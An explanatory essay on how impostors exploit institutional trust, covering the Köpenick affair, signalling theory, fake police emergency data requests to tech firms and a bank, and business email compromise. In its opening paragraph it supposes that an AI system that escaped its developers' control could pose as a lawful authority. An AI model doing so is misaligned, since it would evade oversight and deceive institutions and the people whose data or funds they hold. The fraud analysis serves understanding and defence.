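# Impersonating legitimate authority to extract cooperation from institutions

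## How institutions decide whose requests to honour

Impersonating authority is a kind of fraud in which someone poses as a person with the right to make a request, such as a police officer, a company director or a tax official, to get money, data or access from an institution. The fraud is possible because nobody can see authority directly. A clerk who handles a request sees a uniform, a letterhead, an email address or a signature and infers that the sender is entitled to ask, so an impostor needs only to supply that evidence. In principle, an AI system that has escaped its developers' control could do the same by presenting itself as one with a lawful job to do.

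The most famous case happened in and around Berlin on 16 October 1906. Wilhelm Voigt was a shoemaker with a long criminal record. After his release from a fifteen-year sentence, Wismar and then Berlin refused him a residence permit, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The Captain of Köpenick Badge*. He then pieced together a shabby captain's outfit from junk shops in Berlin and Potsdam, according to The Irish Times' *From cobbler to celebrity*.

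Schneider (2022), in *The Captain of Köpenick and the Uniform Fantasies of German Militarism*, reconstructs what Voigt did with the uniform. Shortly after noon he stopped two small parties of soldiers on their way back from guard duty, said he was acting on the kaiser's instructions, and took ten of them to Köpenick, a small city on Berlin's south-eastern outskirts. He posted guards at the entrances of the town hall, had the local police hold back the crowd, arrested the mayor and sent him by carriage to the main guardhouse in central Berlin. Then he left with the 3,557 marks in the city's cash box, and the police took ten days to find him.

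### What the people in the town hall checked

The soldiers had little to decide, because their instruction manual required them to obey any army officer, even one they had never seen before. Under the military code, a soldier who questioned a superior in front of others could be imprisoned for up to three years. A royal order of 1855 barred policemen from asking an officer for any proof of his standing beyond his uniform, so Voigt met their standard by wearing one.

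People inside the building had more doubts but acted on few of them. The chief municipal secretary, a former soldier, saw nothing wrong with Voigt's dress or manner as a captain, though he privately assumed this was either a madman's obsession or a small military exercise. The treasurer wanted to speak to the mayor before closing the accounts, but started closing them when Voigt threatened to arrest him.

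By the time Voigt reached the mayor, ten armed men were taking his orders and the town's own police were helping him. Each group's obedience served as evidence of his authority for the next, although none of them had learned anything about him beyond what he was wearing, which was a second-hand uniform.

The mayor, Georg Langerhans, was a trained lawyer who had co-edited a reference work on Prussian law, and he asked more than once to see the arrest orders. Voigt replied, "These troops here are my authorization". Langerhans had also noticed that the uniform broke regulations (Voigt wore a cap because he could not find a helmet that fitted), and he told his wife that the man was probably mentally ill, but he still went to the guardhouse. In court, Voigt's lawyers asked Langerhans why he had not challenged the uniform. He said he might have done so if he had had six weeks to think about it.

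**Authentication** means checking that requesters are who they say they are, and **authorisation** means checking that they are entitled to make a particular request. Only Langerhans asked about authorisation. The order of 1855 covered only authentication, and did so badly, since anyone with a little money could buy the proof. Schneider finds that neither the criminal code nor the military code let the army arrest a civilian in this way, so the arrest would have been unlawful even if Voigt had been a real captain in the Guards and passed every identity check.

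Historians have argued over how much the affair reveals about Germany in particular. David Blackbourn thought it demonstrated a servile mentality, while Benjamin Ziemann read the public hilarity that followed as a sign that militarism was a popular role play. Schneider thinks the fraud was plausible, and therefore worked, since the army outranked the police and rumours of a military coup had circulated for years. His reading is the most useful here because it explains how Voigt could rely on the respect people already had for officers.

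### Legitimacy

Voigt borrowed **legitimacy**, the accepted right of a person or body to make a request that others ought to honour. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) distinguished this from power, which he defined as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, on whatever basis. Legitimate authority depends on belief among the people asked to obey, and Weber classified it by what they believe in: the legality of a set of rules and of the offices created under them, the sanctity of tradition, or the exceptional qualities of one individual. When the mayor, Langerhans, asked about his legitimacy, Voigt pointed to bayonets, which was an appeal to power.

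Most requests that reach a bank or a telephone company rest on legal authority, which belongs to an office. Anyone who holds the office can use that authority, even a complete stranger. This is very convenient, but it is also why impersonation works. Unlike a prophet's followers, who know the prophet, a clerk who deals with a detective usually knows only that detectives may make such requests.

Legitimacy also makes cooperation easier to obtain. *Legitimacy, power, and authority* reads Weber as saying that an order is least stable when people follow it purely for their own advantage, more stable when they follow it out of habit, and most stable when they believe it is binding. Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, spent much of his career testing a version of this claim on the police. For *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* (2003), he and Jason Sunshine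 surveyed New Yorkers twice and compared legitimacy with more calculating reasons for going along with the police, such as fear of getting caught or a belief that the police are good at fighting crime. Legitimacy strongly influenced whether people said they obeyed the law, helped the police and supported giving them wider powers, and it depended mainly on whether people thought the police used fair procedures. In *Legitimacy and Cooperation* (2008), Tyler and Fagan followed New York residents over time and found that fair treatment in a personal encounter raised legitimacy even when the outcome went against the person.

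The part about fairness is in doubt. Sunshine and Tyler surveyed each group of people only once, and they conceded that the causation might run the other way. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) surveyed 617 people in three waves, most of them living in crime hot spots in Baltimore, and found little evidence that seeing the police as fair led people to feel more obliged to obey them later. There was some sign that people who already felt obliged to obey came to see the police as fairer. Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, also find a lack of evidence that fair treatment causes people to comply with the law.

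Those criticisms mostly do not challenge the link between legitimacy and cooperation, which matters more here than how authorities earn legitimacy. However, the surveys asked ordinary residents about the police and did not cover staff answering requests at work. Extending the result to institutions is an inference, though probably a safe one, because staff are also citizens and often have a legal duty to cooperate. If it holds, the more an authority deserves its good reputation, the more useful that reputation is to someone who can imitate the authority.

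### Why institutions do not examine every request afresh

A telephone company that took nothing on trust would have to check, before giving a detective any records, that the detective and the case exist, that the records bear on the case and that the law allows their release. It would be redoing the detective's work with less information. It would also be slow, and other institutions would presumably treat its own requests the same way. Checking was slow on a small scale in Köpenick. After Voigt had gone, some city councillors tried to confirm the story with the district administrator and the army's headquarters in Berlin, but both offices at first took the enquiry for a practical joke and put off answering.

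Game theorists have a simple model of the compromise that institutions make. In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann model a truster who meets a stranger without knowing whether the stranger will honour trust or abuse it. If the share of honest strangers is high enough, the truster does better by trusting everyone, because the gains from good dealings outweigh the losses from bad ones. Below that threshold, the truster does better by trusting no one, and honest strangers lose out too unless they can show that they are honest.

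### Signs and mimics

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta built their theory of trust around that last condition. In their view, a truster must first judge whether the other person has the qualities that would make them trustworthy. Nobody can observe honesty or a legal mandate directly, so the truster looks for signs of it and must then judge whether those signs are genuine. They call someone a mimic if that person lacks a quality and deliberately displays the sign of it so that others will think they have it.

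Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, gives the conditions under which a sign can be relied on. Write B for what a person gains when others believe them and c for what the sign costs them to show. The sign sorts the honest from the mimics perfectly if

- for an honest person, B is greater than c, and
- for a mimic, B is less than c.

An honest person almost always meets the first condition, because showing a badge one already owns costs nearly nothing. Everything turns on the second.

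A sign can pass this test even when it costs both sides the same, provided that the honest have more to gain. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's model the honest party expects to deal with the truster again and the cheat does not. Let R be what each side gets from one honest dealing, T what a cheat gets from abusing trust once, P what each gets if there is no dealing at all, and δ the chance that an honest relationship continues for another round. A sign with cost c then separates the two when

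R/(1 − δ) − P > c > T − P.

For example, let R be 3, T be 5, P be 1 and δ be 0.8. Being trusted is then worth 15 − 1 = 14 to the honest party and 5 − 1 = 4 to the cheat, so a sign that lowers the sender's payoff by between 4 and 14 is worth sending only for the honest party. Advertising can be such a sign. A maker of poor goods pays the same for an advertisement as a maker of good ones, but has less reason to buy it because dissatisfied customers do not come back.

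Requests made in the name of an institution seldom have this helpful structure, because an impostor usually gains more from them than a real official does. A police officer gains little personally from one set of telephone records, and a finance director gains nothing extra from one paid invoice, while a thief might make a year's income from either. A sign of official standing is therefore worth relying on only if it is much easier for the real official to show than for anyone else.

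The familiar signs vary widely in this respect. One of them, the email domain, is the part of an address after the @. A mimic can fake it by **spoofing**, which makes a message appear to come from an address that did not send it, or imitate it by registering a **look-alike domain** that resembles the real one. Another sign, the **digital signature**, is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a document and that nobody has altered it since.

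| Sign | Cost to the real holder | Cost to a mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Letterhead | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, for anyone who has seen one letter |
| Email domain | A small fee and some upkeep | Little for a look-alike; more for the real domain if its owner guards against spoofing |
| Uniform | Nothing extra, since it comes with the job | The price of the clothes, the skill to act the part, and the risk of arrest on the spot |
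| Personal acquaintance | Years of dealings, undertaken for other reasons | Very high to build up, much lower to imitate at a distance |
| Signing key | Small, once someone has set it up | Prohibitive without the key; with a stolen key, almost nothing |

Voigt's impersonation in uniform was harder and more dangerous than using a fake letterhead would have been, mostly because he had to stay in character for hours in front of soldiers and risked prison if he slipped.

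Acquaintance is probably the best of the older signs when people meet face to face. At a distance, people can recognise an acquaintance only by what the channel carries, which on the telephone is a voice. A manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, once took a call from a Norwegian ship owner who needed £200,000 within half an hour to free a ship held in Amsterdam. The manager sent the instruction to pay while the man was still on the line. A trainee asked how he could be sure who was calling, since voices are easy to imitate. The manager had excellent reasons to trust the ship owner, but they didn't establish that the caller was the ship owner.

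Przepiorka and Diekmann show why institutions often shouldn't require everyone to demonstrate their honesty with signs that take money or effort to produce. When most strangers are honest, signs that separate them from the dishonest leave the parties worse off overall than trust alone, because every honest person has to produce the sign. In laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, giving people the chance to signal did not raise the overall level of trust, and lowered it under some conditions. They attribute this to the many players who honoured trust even though cheating would have earned them more.

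However, the experimenters fixed the mix of players in advance, whereas outside the laboratory impostors go where checking is lax. In James Fearon's model in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), the amount of mimicry and the effort put into detection depend on each other. If detection is even moderately accurate, mimicry can settle at a low level when the stakes are as high as they are in a genocide. That level depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences. As is typical of such games, if impostors were any rarer, the targets would stop bothering to check, and impostors would come back. An institution that honours every request because nearly all of them are genuine is therefore likely to attract more impostors.

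### Three ways to misuse authority

Signalling theory concentrates on imitation, but people can misuse authority in other ways, which defeat different checks. For example, the signing key in the table is almost impossible to imitate but may be quite easy to steal.

**Forging the signs** means imitating the evidence of authority without holding any, as Voigt did with his uniform. Because the forger has no real authority, a good enough authentication check stops him. A call to Voigt's supposed regiment would have ended the affair if anyone had made it and got an answer.

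**Taking over a genuine credential** means using evidence that is real but belongs to someone else. The usual modern form is the **compromised account**, a genuine account that an outsider controls. The evidence is genuine and passes inspection, so the recipient has to reach the real owner by some other route, or the issuer has to cancel the credential. Cancelling it is called **revocation**, and the issuer can do it only once someone notices the theft. Voigt's method was similar, since his ten soldiers and their rifles were real but he had no right to command them.

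**Abusing authority one really holds** requires no deception about identity. A police officer who uses his own login to look up a former partner's address will pass any authentication check. An institution can catch him by asking Langerhans's question, whether this person may make this request. That is harder than verifying his identity because the answer depends on the law and the facts of the case.

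Any check strict enough to stop some impostors will also turn away people with every right to ask. **False acceptance** is honouring an impostor's request, and **false refusal** is turning away a genuine one. In Köpenick, the consequences of the two errors fell on different people. A soldier who wrongly refused a real captain faced prison. If he obeyed a fake one, the loss fell mainly on the town, though the army later opened a disciplinary investigation into the soldiers. Obedience was therefore the sensible choice for nearly everyone Voigt met that afternoon. A company that receives an emergency data request, in which police ask for a customer's data without a court order because someone's life is in danger, has a better reason to agree quickly, since a false refusal may harm the person in danger.

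## Fake emergency data requests to technology companies

Telephone and social media companies usually have records of where a customer lives, their phone numbers and email addresses, and the internet addresses they connect from. US police normally need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to get such records, except when they make an emergency data request (EDR). KrebsOnSecurity (2022), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, described in March how hackers were sending fake EDRs from police email accounts they had broken into. A follow-up that April listed genuine uses of EDRs, including finding abducted children, possible terrorists and people who have written online about harming themselves.

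### The emergency exception in US law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what these companies may reveal. Under section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, reproduced by FindLaw, a company that offers communication or storage services to the public may not knowingly give the contents of customers' messages to anyone, or other customer records to a governmental body. Two of the exceptions, subsection (b)(8) for message contents and (c)(4) for records, let the company disclose to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay.

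Both clauses use the word "may", so a company that refuses an emergency request does not breach section 2702, and the police can still go to a judge. If the company agrees, no judge reviews the request first. The section does not require the request to take a particular form or include proof that the danger is real. The company only has to believe there is an emergency, and nearly everything it knows about the emergency comes from the person making the request.

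The clauses require a good-faith belief that there is an emergency, but the recipient must actually be a governmental entity. Read literally, (b)(8) does not cover a company that sends someone's private messages to a fake detective, even if its staff acted in good faith. Subsection (c)(6), however, lets a company give customer records to "any person other than a governmental entity", according to the official text at GovInfo. Section 2702 therefore does not forbid giving a customer's home address to a criminal, though other laws or the company's own privacy promises may.

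### What good faith protects a company from

A customer whose data went to the wrong person might sue the company. Section 2707(e), in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), makes good-faith reliance on a warrant, a court order, a grand jury subpoena or a "statutory authorization" a complete defence to any civil or criminal action, under this law or any other. The section does not mention the emergency clauses, but a federal appeals court has applied the defence to them.

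In that case an officer told Verizon Wireless there was an emergency, and Verizon released records about Matthew Alexander. According to Midpage's summary, a state judge later excluded the records from the criminal case against him because no emergency had justified taking them without a warrant. Alexander then sued Verizon, arguing that the officer's account had been too vague to rely on. Elrod (2017), writing for the court, found that Verizon had acted in good faith and upheld the dismissal of his claim. Nowell (2018), in *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Servs. LLC*, points out that the standard was objective, so the company's conduct had to be reasonable as well as sincere.

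*Sams v. Yahoo! Inc* (2013, Justia), an earlier suit over subpoenas that the plaintiff called invalid, gives some idea of what counts as reasonable. The court held that the defence applies when a subpoena is valid on its face and has no irregularity that would put the company on notice.

Real officials made the requests in both cases, so neither decision settles what happens when the officer is a fake. The company would presumably argue that it relied on the emergency clause in good faith, and the Yahoo test suggests that the outcome would depend on the details of the request. A plausibly worded request from a genuine police domain would help the company's case, while one that cited the wrong country's laws would hurt it.

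If courts extend the defence that far, a US company deceived by a careful forgery could face embarrassment and perhaps trouble with regulators, but it probably won't have to pay damages. The person whose address it disclosed bears most of the loss, as the town did in the Köpenick case.

### From police mailbox to victim

An impostor begins by getting a sender address that the company will accept. Most break into a genuine police or government mailbox. Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent who founded Kodex, a firm that screens police requests for technology companies, told KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that they mostly do this with phishing emails and malware that steals passwords. Others register a domain that resembles a real agency's. WIRED reported that in September 2025 Charter Communications, a large US internet provider, gave a customer's personal details to an impostor who used such a domain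 to pose as an officer of a Florida sheriff's office.

The impostor then asserts an emergency. The owner of a doxing website, which publishes other people's private details, told KrebsOnSecurity that impostors usually claim a threat of terrorist violence and give a reason to think someone's life is in danger. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies, describes messages from December 2023 warning that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company sent the data at once. Such a claim meets the legal test in section 2702 and gives the reviewer a reason not to spend an hour checking it.

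KrebsOnSecurity reports that the departments handling legal demands typically comply with ordinary ones if the documents are in order and the email appears to come from a real police domain. An emergency request needs no court documents, so reviewers have to rely mostly on the domain. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, said that most providers had no real way to verify a warrant or subpoena and would comply "as long as it looks right". Reviewers also handle many emergency requests (Verizon alone counted more than 36,000 in the second half of 2023), and refusing a real one could lead to a death.

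If the reviewer accepts the story, the company sends the data. In the best-known cases, this was basic subscriber information, such as a home address, phone number, email address and IP address. Someone who knew only a username could then learn the account holder's name and where they lived.

*US tech giants duped into giving up data*, a 2022 Bloomberg investigation published by SCMP, contains the worst accounts of how criminals have used data obtained this way. Four federal law enforcement officials and two industry investigators told Bloomberg that criminals had used it to target particular women and minors. In some cases, they said, the criminals pressed victims to make and share sexual material and retaliated against those who refused. The sources were anonymous and gave no number of victims, but the officials and investigators told much the same story. They also said that victims could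 do nothing to prevent it except not have an account. Suspicion can help the targets of other frauds, but here the impostor doesn't contact the customer until the company has handed over the data.

### Why one weak mailbox is enough

The United States has about 18,000 police jurisdictions, and companies with users abroad also receive requests from foreign police. A reviewer in California cannot know the officers of a small department in Ohio or in another country. Rasch told KrebsOnSecurity that nobody keeps a validated list of the people entitled to make these requests, and that such a list would change constantly. Even with one, he said, the system would be only as secure as the least secure police email account.

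A little arithmetic makes the same point. Let p be the chance that a given agency has at least one compromised account at a given moment, and suppose for simplicity that agencies are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of 18,000 agencies has a compromised account is then

1 − (1 − p)^18,000.

If p is one in ten thousand, which would be a remarkable record for any organisation, the result is about 83 per cent. If p is one in a thousand, the result is close to 100 per cent, and the expected number of such agencies is about 18. Real agencies are neither identical nor independent, but the impostor can choose among all of them, so it hardly matters how well the average one protects its email. Even a distant department will often do, because the impostor can usually explain why it, rather than a nearer one, needs the records.

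Centralising the system would be of limited help. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that the FBI could vouch for every state and local force, but doubted that it could confirm in real time that a request came from a particular small department. The FBI has also had security lapses, such as in November 2021, when intruders used a coding error in an FBI website for police to send a false alert to thousands of state and local agencies from a real fbi.gov address.

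No one reliably cancels stolen accounts quickly, either. Donahue told KrebsOnSecurity in November 2024 that over nine months he had contacted CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, more than a dozen times about compromised .gov addresses it did not know about.

### The companies that complied in 2021 and 2022

Much of the early activity came from teenagers. The Recursion Team was a small criminal group whose founder, according to KrebsOnSecurity, was a 14-year-old in the United Kingdom. It specialised in taking over people's phone numbers and in "swatting", or reporting a false bomb threat or hostage-taking to send armed police to the target's home. Swatting had already taught the group how people react to an invented emergency. A fake EDR also relies on one, but its sender poses as the police instead of as a citizen calling them. In March 2021 the founder offered a government mailbox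 in Argentina for $150, and in April advertised fake subpoenas and data requests at $100 to $250 each.

Security researchers at Unit 221B and Palo Alto Networks identified another founding member of the Recursion Team as the later leader of LAPSUS$, a group that broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and other large companies in the months before March 2022. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, says hackers linked to LAPSUS$ sent fake requests to Apple, Meta and Discord in 2021 and 2022. Apple and Meta gave out addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses in 2021. Three of Bloomberg's sources said Google, Snap and Twitter had also complied.

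Of these cases, only Discord's comes with a public account of what the company checked. Early in 2022, someone asked Discord for the internet address history of accounts tied to the phone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana. Discord complied. When Krebs asked about the request, Discord said that it had come from a genuine police account, that its staff had confirmed this in line with company policy, and that it had learned only later that an outsider controlled the account. Discord's procedure verified the police account, but the company had no way to tell who was using it.

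### Treaty requests and a bank's certified mail

In March 2024 a criminal posted photographs of a fake emergency request sent to PayPal. It took the form of a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one country's authorities ask another's for help gathering evidence. PayPal refused the request, which concerned a supposed investigation into child trafficking and, according to the FBI, included a case number and a legal code for verification.

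The FBI gives no reason for the refusal, but its advice to reviewers in the same notice suggests what may have been wrong with the request. It tells them to look for pasted signatures and logos, and to check whether the laws cited are ones the supposed sender would use. A foreign police force, for instance, would not attach a US subpoena. Treaty requests also normally pass between governments, so one sent directly to a company is unusual, whoever sent it. Even if an impostor sends it from a compromised official mailbox, the real address does not show that the request was authorised.

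In September 2026, Revolut, a British online bank with more than 80 million customers, confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters writing from a genuine government address. According to notices to customers, described in International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026), the request came from an unauthorised account on a real government domain and passed the technical checks on the sender's domain. Those checks show which domain sent a message but aren't designed to verify that the sender was authorised to use it.

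Most of the other details come from the hackers themselves. They told journalists they had begun about six months earlier by taking over a certified mailbox belonging to the Italian police, according to Il Post's *Revolut ha consegnato i dati di centinaia di clienti a criminali informatici* (2026). Certified email has the legal standing of a registered letter in Italy, so this was a stronger sign of authority than an ordinary police address. They wrote to Revolut's Lithuanian office about a supposed investigation by prosecutors in Milan. They claimed to have exchanged messages with the bank for several months while posing as law enforcement, according to The Irish Times' *Hackers say they breached Italian state email to target Revolut ‘crypto whales’* (2026). They supplied screenshots of email headers as evidence, and Il Post's sources in the Italian interior ministry said the police were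 looking into the matter.

A source familiar with the matter put the number of victims at around 680 across several European countries, according to Euronews' *Hackers impersonating government agency hit Revolut customers in the UK* (2026). Revolut has said only that a limited number of customers were affected.

The kind of request Revolut received is also unclear. Martin describes emergency data requests, but the hackers described a European investigation order. Under a 2014 directive, a court or prosecutor in one EU country can use such an order to have evidence gathered in another. The order normally goes to the other country's authorities, which then approach the bank. If the hackers are telling the truth, Revolut accepted an order that should not have come directly from an Italian email account, even if a real prosecutor had written it. Il Post also reports that the bank did not contact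 the Italian police to confirm the request, despite the amount of data involved.

Revolut disclosed far more than the basic details that Apple and Meta gave out. Its notices to customers listed copies of passports and driving licences, identity-verification selfies, bank statements, and transaction histories, including Bitcoin transactions. Many of the victims worked in cryptocurrency businesses, and a thief who knows their holdings and home addresses has a strong reason to rob them at home. Other institutions also use passports and selfies to verify customers, so Revolut may have given the fraudsters what they need to impersonate the victims elsewhere. One victim, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Marc Zeller, complained that the bank had recently threatened to close his account unless he supplied a lot more data.

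Revolut said that nobody had stolen money from the accounts or broken into its systems. The perpetrators demanded payment to keep the data private, and the bank declined to comment on the demand.

### The trade in police accounts

The person who sends a fake request may not be the person who broke into the mailbox. The FBI issued its notice in November 2024 because it had seen more criminals advertising stolen government accounts and help with using them. In August 2023, one criminal offered to teach others how to make fake requests for $100. In March 2024, another claimed to control government mailboxes from more than 25 countries. In August 2024, a third advertised US government accounts along with real stolen subpoenas that a buyer could use to pose as an officer.

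The FBI also says that these sellers use "emergency data request" loosely, to cover forged subpoenas and treaty requests as well as emergency requests. An advertisement for EDRs may therefore be offering a forged subpoena or treaty request instead.

By late 2024, some sellers handled the entire request for the buyer. KrebsOnSecurity found one who charged between $1,000 and $3,000 per successful request and offered a refund if the company did not answer. Others sold only the login, leaving the buyer to forge any documents and bear the risk. Asking prices had apparently risen about tenfold since the Recursion Team's 2021 advertisement, which might mean that companies had become harder to fool or that buyers had found more profitable uses for the data. Two price lists from different sellers are not enough to show which explanation is right, and an asking price does not prove a sale.

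*Cyber Intel Brief* (Miller-Osborn, 2026), written for the security company Dataminr, describes the most recent offers on record. Forum posts from February 2026 advertised US police mailboxes at $1,000 each, an account on the Kodex portal at $2,000 and a forged police identity card for another $500. Dataminr has an interest in making such posts sound alarming because it sells the monitoring that finds them. The brief also does not show that anybody bought the accounts or that they worked, so it is best treated as a lead for further investigation.

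There is somewhat better evidence that such goods are real. 404 Media's *Hackers Are Selling Hacked Police Emails to Try to Grab Personal Data* reports that a hacker wrote to a reporter from what seemed to be the personal account of a former prime minister of Montenegro and attached what purported to be Montenegrin government documents. Donahue's calls to CISA about compromised .gov addresses and the disclosures by Discord and Revolut also suggest a steady supply.

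These prices give a rough figure for c, which in signalling theory is what a mimic pays to show a sign. If the advertisements are genuine, an outsider can pass as a police officer for about $1,000. That is expensive for a prank but trivial for someone who hopes to rob or blackmail the owner of a large cryptocurrency account.

### Requests to freeze or seize funds

As banks and cryptocurrency exchanges became targets, criminals had reason to ask for more than data. Donahue told KrebsOnSecurity in 2024 that companies considering his service worried about criminals who use false police requests to freeze the money in an account and sometimes seize it.

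The article illustrates the danger he described with a hypothetical case. An impostor with a government mailbox asks a company to freeze an account, claiming it belongs to a suspect in terrorist financing or child exploitation. Days or weeks later, the impostor asks the company to transfer the funds to a wallet that investigators supposedly control.

This might work because of the order of the requests. A freeze looks cautious because nothing leaves the company and staff can lift it later, so a reviewer will probably demand less proof for it than for a transfer. When the second request arrives, the reviewer has already helped the sender once. Donahue says that making a first request without asking for information makes the recipient feel valued and builds trust. Unlike the cheats in Przepiorka and Diekmann's model, an impostor who plans two requests from the start has a reason to build the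 relationship, at least until the money is transferred.

The emergency clauses of section 2702 cover the disclosure of data and do not authorize anyone to take funds, so a company that transferred money because of an email would need to find protection elsewhere. No published case yet documents a company losing customers' funds in exactly this way, but the hackers claim to have corresponded with Revolut for months, which suggests that impostors have the patience to attempt it.

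### Prosecutions

The clearest convictions came from a case in which the criminals also broke into police systems. In May 2022, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) said it was investigating reports of intruders in an online portal that gives access to 16 federal law enforcement databases. Officers used this portal to look up information, and police send requests to companies through separate websites. Prosecutors charged two men, Sagar Steven Singh and Nicholas Ceraolo, in March 2023, and both pleaded guilty in 2024.

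The two men had got in with an officer's stolen password, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft and Computer Hacking*). Both belonged to a group that collected people's social security numbers and other details, threatened to post them on its website, and took payment not to. Singh sent one victim their own social security number, driving licence number and home address, and threatened to harm the victim's family unless the victim gave him the passwords to their Instagram accounts. He then told the victim to sell the accounts and give him the proceeds.

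Ceraolo received 25 months in prison on 30 May 2025, and Singh received 27 months a few days later. A Homeland Security Investigations official said the defendants had also faked life-threatening situations to get around the normal legal process, and QNS's *Forest Hills hacker gets 25 months for breaching law enforcement portal* (2025) adds that they had posed as police to defraud social media companies. However, their convictions were for conspiracy to commit computer intrusion and for aggravated identity theft, so a search for fake emergency requests in a table of offences would miss this case.

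Others have faced lighter consequences, or none that became public. British police detained seven people aged 16 to 21 in connection with LAPSUS$ in March 2022. In 2023, a London judge sent one teenage member to a secure hospital indefinitely and gave another a youth rehabilitation order for hacking and blackmailing companies. The doxing site's owner told KrebsOnSecurity that police had arrested the Recursion Team's teenage founder several times over fake requests, and that the founder went back to sending them after each release. The owner was not a neutral source, because a rival of the founder had paid him to display the founder's private details.

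Weaver thought in 2022 that fear of prison kept fake requests from being more common, since sending one takes little skill. Krebs found members of several forums looking for someone else to send a request for them, which fits that view. Two years later, the FBI described a market in which buyers can pay a seller in another country to take the risk of prison.

### Why nobody has counted the successes

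The only annual report that section 2702 requires is the Attorney General's report to Congress, under subsection (d), on the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received emergency disclosures. That figure excludes disclosures to state and local police. It also excludes any disclosure to an impostor, because the data never reached the department.

Companies are better placed to count fake requests, but they can count only the ones they discover. Discord believed the request it received was genuine until it learned of the compromise, and companies' statistics include any fake that nobody questions as a real emergency. Companies also have little reason to publicize the fakes they find. At Kodex, about 30 per cent of emergency requests in one year failed a second check, but some of those may have come from real officers.

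The criminals publish numbers, mostly to attract customers. WIRED's source for the Charter case, who belonged to the group behind the request, claimed up to 500 successful requests. He had reason to exaggerate, and nobody outside the group has confirmed the figure. But it isn't absurd, since 500 requests over several years would be well under one per cent of the emergency requests Verizon alone receives in that time.

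## Business email compromise and the authority to order payments

**Business email compromise (BEC)** is fraud in which someone poses as an executive, supplier or adviser by email to redirect a payment or obtain information. A company that pays the wrong account usually finds out, because the real supplier eventually asks for its money, so BEC is much better documented than fake emergency data requests, where a company may never learn that the detective it gave data to was fake.

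### How a company approves a payment

Large organisations split up the job of paying bills so that nobody can send money out alone. The details vary, but a payment to a supplier usually goes something like this:

1. A manager with a budget orders something, and the supplier later sends an invoice.
2. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays bills, compares the invoice with the order and with a record that the goods arrived.
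3. Someone senior enough for the amount approves it.
4. The payment system fills in the supplier's account number from a stored record.
5. A treasurer or another second person releases the payment, and the bank sends it.

Dual approval is the rule that two people must agree before the money leaves.

Most of these steps concern whether the company owes the money. The account number gets less attention because everyone assumes a colleague checked it when it went into the record. Suppliers sometimes change banks and send a form or an email, often to someone fairly junior, asking for the record to be updated. Updating it looks like clerical work because it involves no spending, but whoever controls the record decides where every later payment to the supplier goes.

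The bank mostly checks that the instruction came from someone its customer has authorised, that the account holds enough money and perhaps that the payment is not very unusual for that customer. It cannot tell whether the supplier has really changed bank accounts. In some countries, banks also offer a payee-name check, which compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account.

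### Where the impostor comes in

In the false-executive fraud, the impostor poses as an executive and orders the payment without sending an invoice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described this in October 2018, after investigating nine listed companies that had fallen for BEC. The companies lost between $1 million and more than $45 million each and recovered little of it, according to *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* (Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues). In some of the frauds, criminals used an executive's name to email finance staff and tell them to wire large sums. The companies had rules for approving payments, but staff did not understand them well enough, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2018). An employee who is unsure of the rules will probably defer to someone who seems entitled to override them.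 Criminals have since committed the same fraud by video call, as at the engineering firm Arup.

Posing as a supplier takes less nerve than giving orders, because the impostor only uses a creditor's ordinary right to say where it wants to be paid. Other companies in the SEC's investigation had paid false vendors, and often learned of it only when the real ones asked about unpaid invoices, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Report on Cyber Fraud Against Public Companies, Internal Control Requirements*. In Baltimore, a fraudster began in December 2024 with a fake supplier contact form and got accounts payable staff to change a vendor's bank details. The city sent $1.52 million to the wrong account and recovered less than half, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*. Fraudsters also impersonate investment managers. A workers'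 union in Massachusetts lost $6.4 million in January 2023 after an email that seemed to come from its investment manager, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged.

An impostor who hijacks an email thread is harder to spot because the conversation and the payment are real. In April 2022, the city of Portland, Oregon, was due to pay $1.4 million to Central City Concern, a nonprofit that was building affordable housing. Ellis (2022), in *Before Portland lost $1.4 million in cyber breach*, uses city emails to reconstruct what happened. A few days before the payment, a housing bureau employee who requested wire transfers probably gave a password to a phishing site. The intruder could then read the correspondence and pose convincingly as an official of the nonprofit.

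The city treasurer, Brigid O'Callaghan, noticed that the name on the receiving account was not the nonprofit's. She wanted to be sure that the bureau's finance staff had spoken to someone they knew at the nonprofit. Two officials assured her that the bank details were correct, and she released the money. The staff believed the nonprofit had confirmed the details, but the confirmation came from the impostor, whose emails carried the nonprofit's logo. City officials realised this only after a second attempted theft on 17 May.

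Portland had in effect used a payee-name check and dual approval. Both failed because the treasurer relied on the housing bureau, which relied on the thief. As in Köpenick, each person's cooperation reassured the next. A callback, which confirms a request through contact details obtained independently of it, would probably have stopped the payment.

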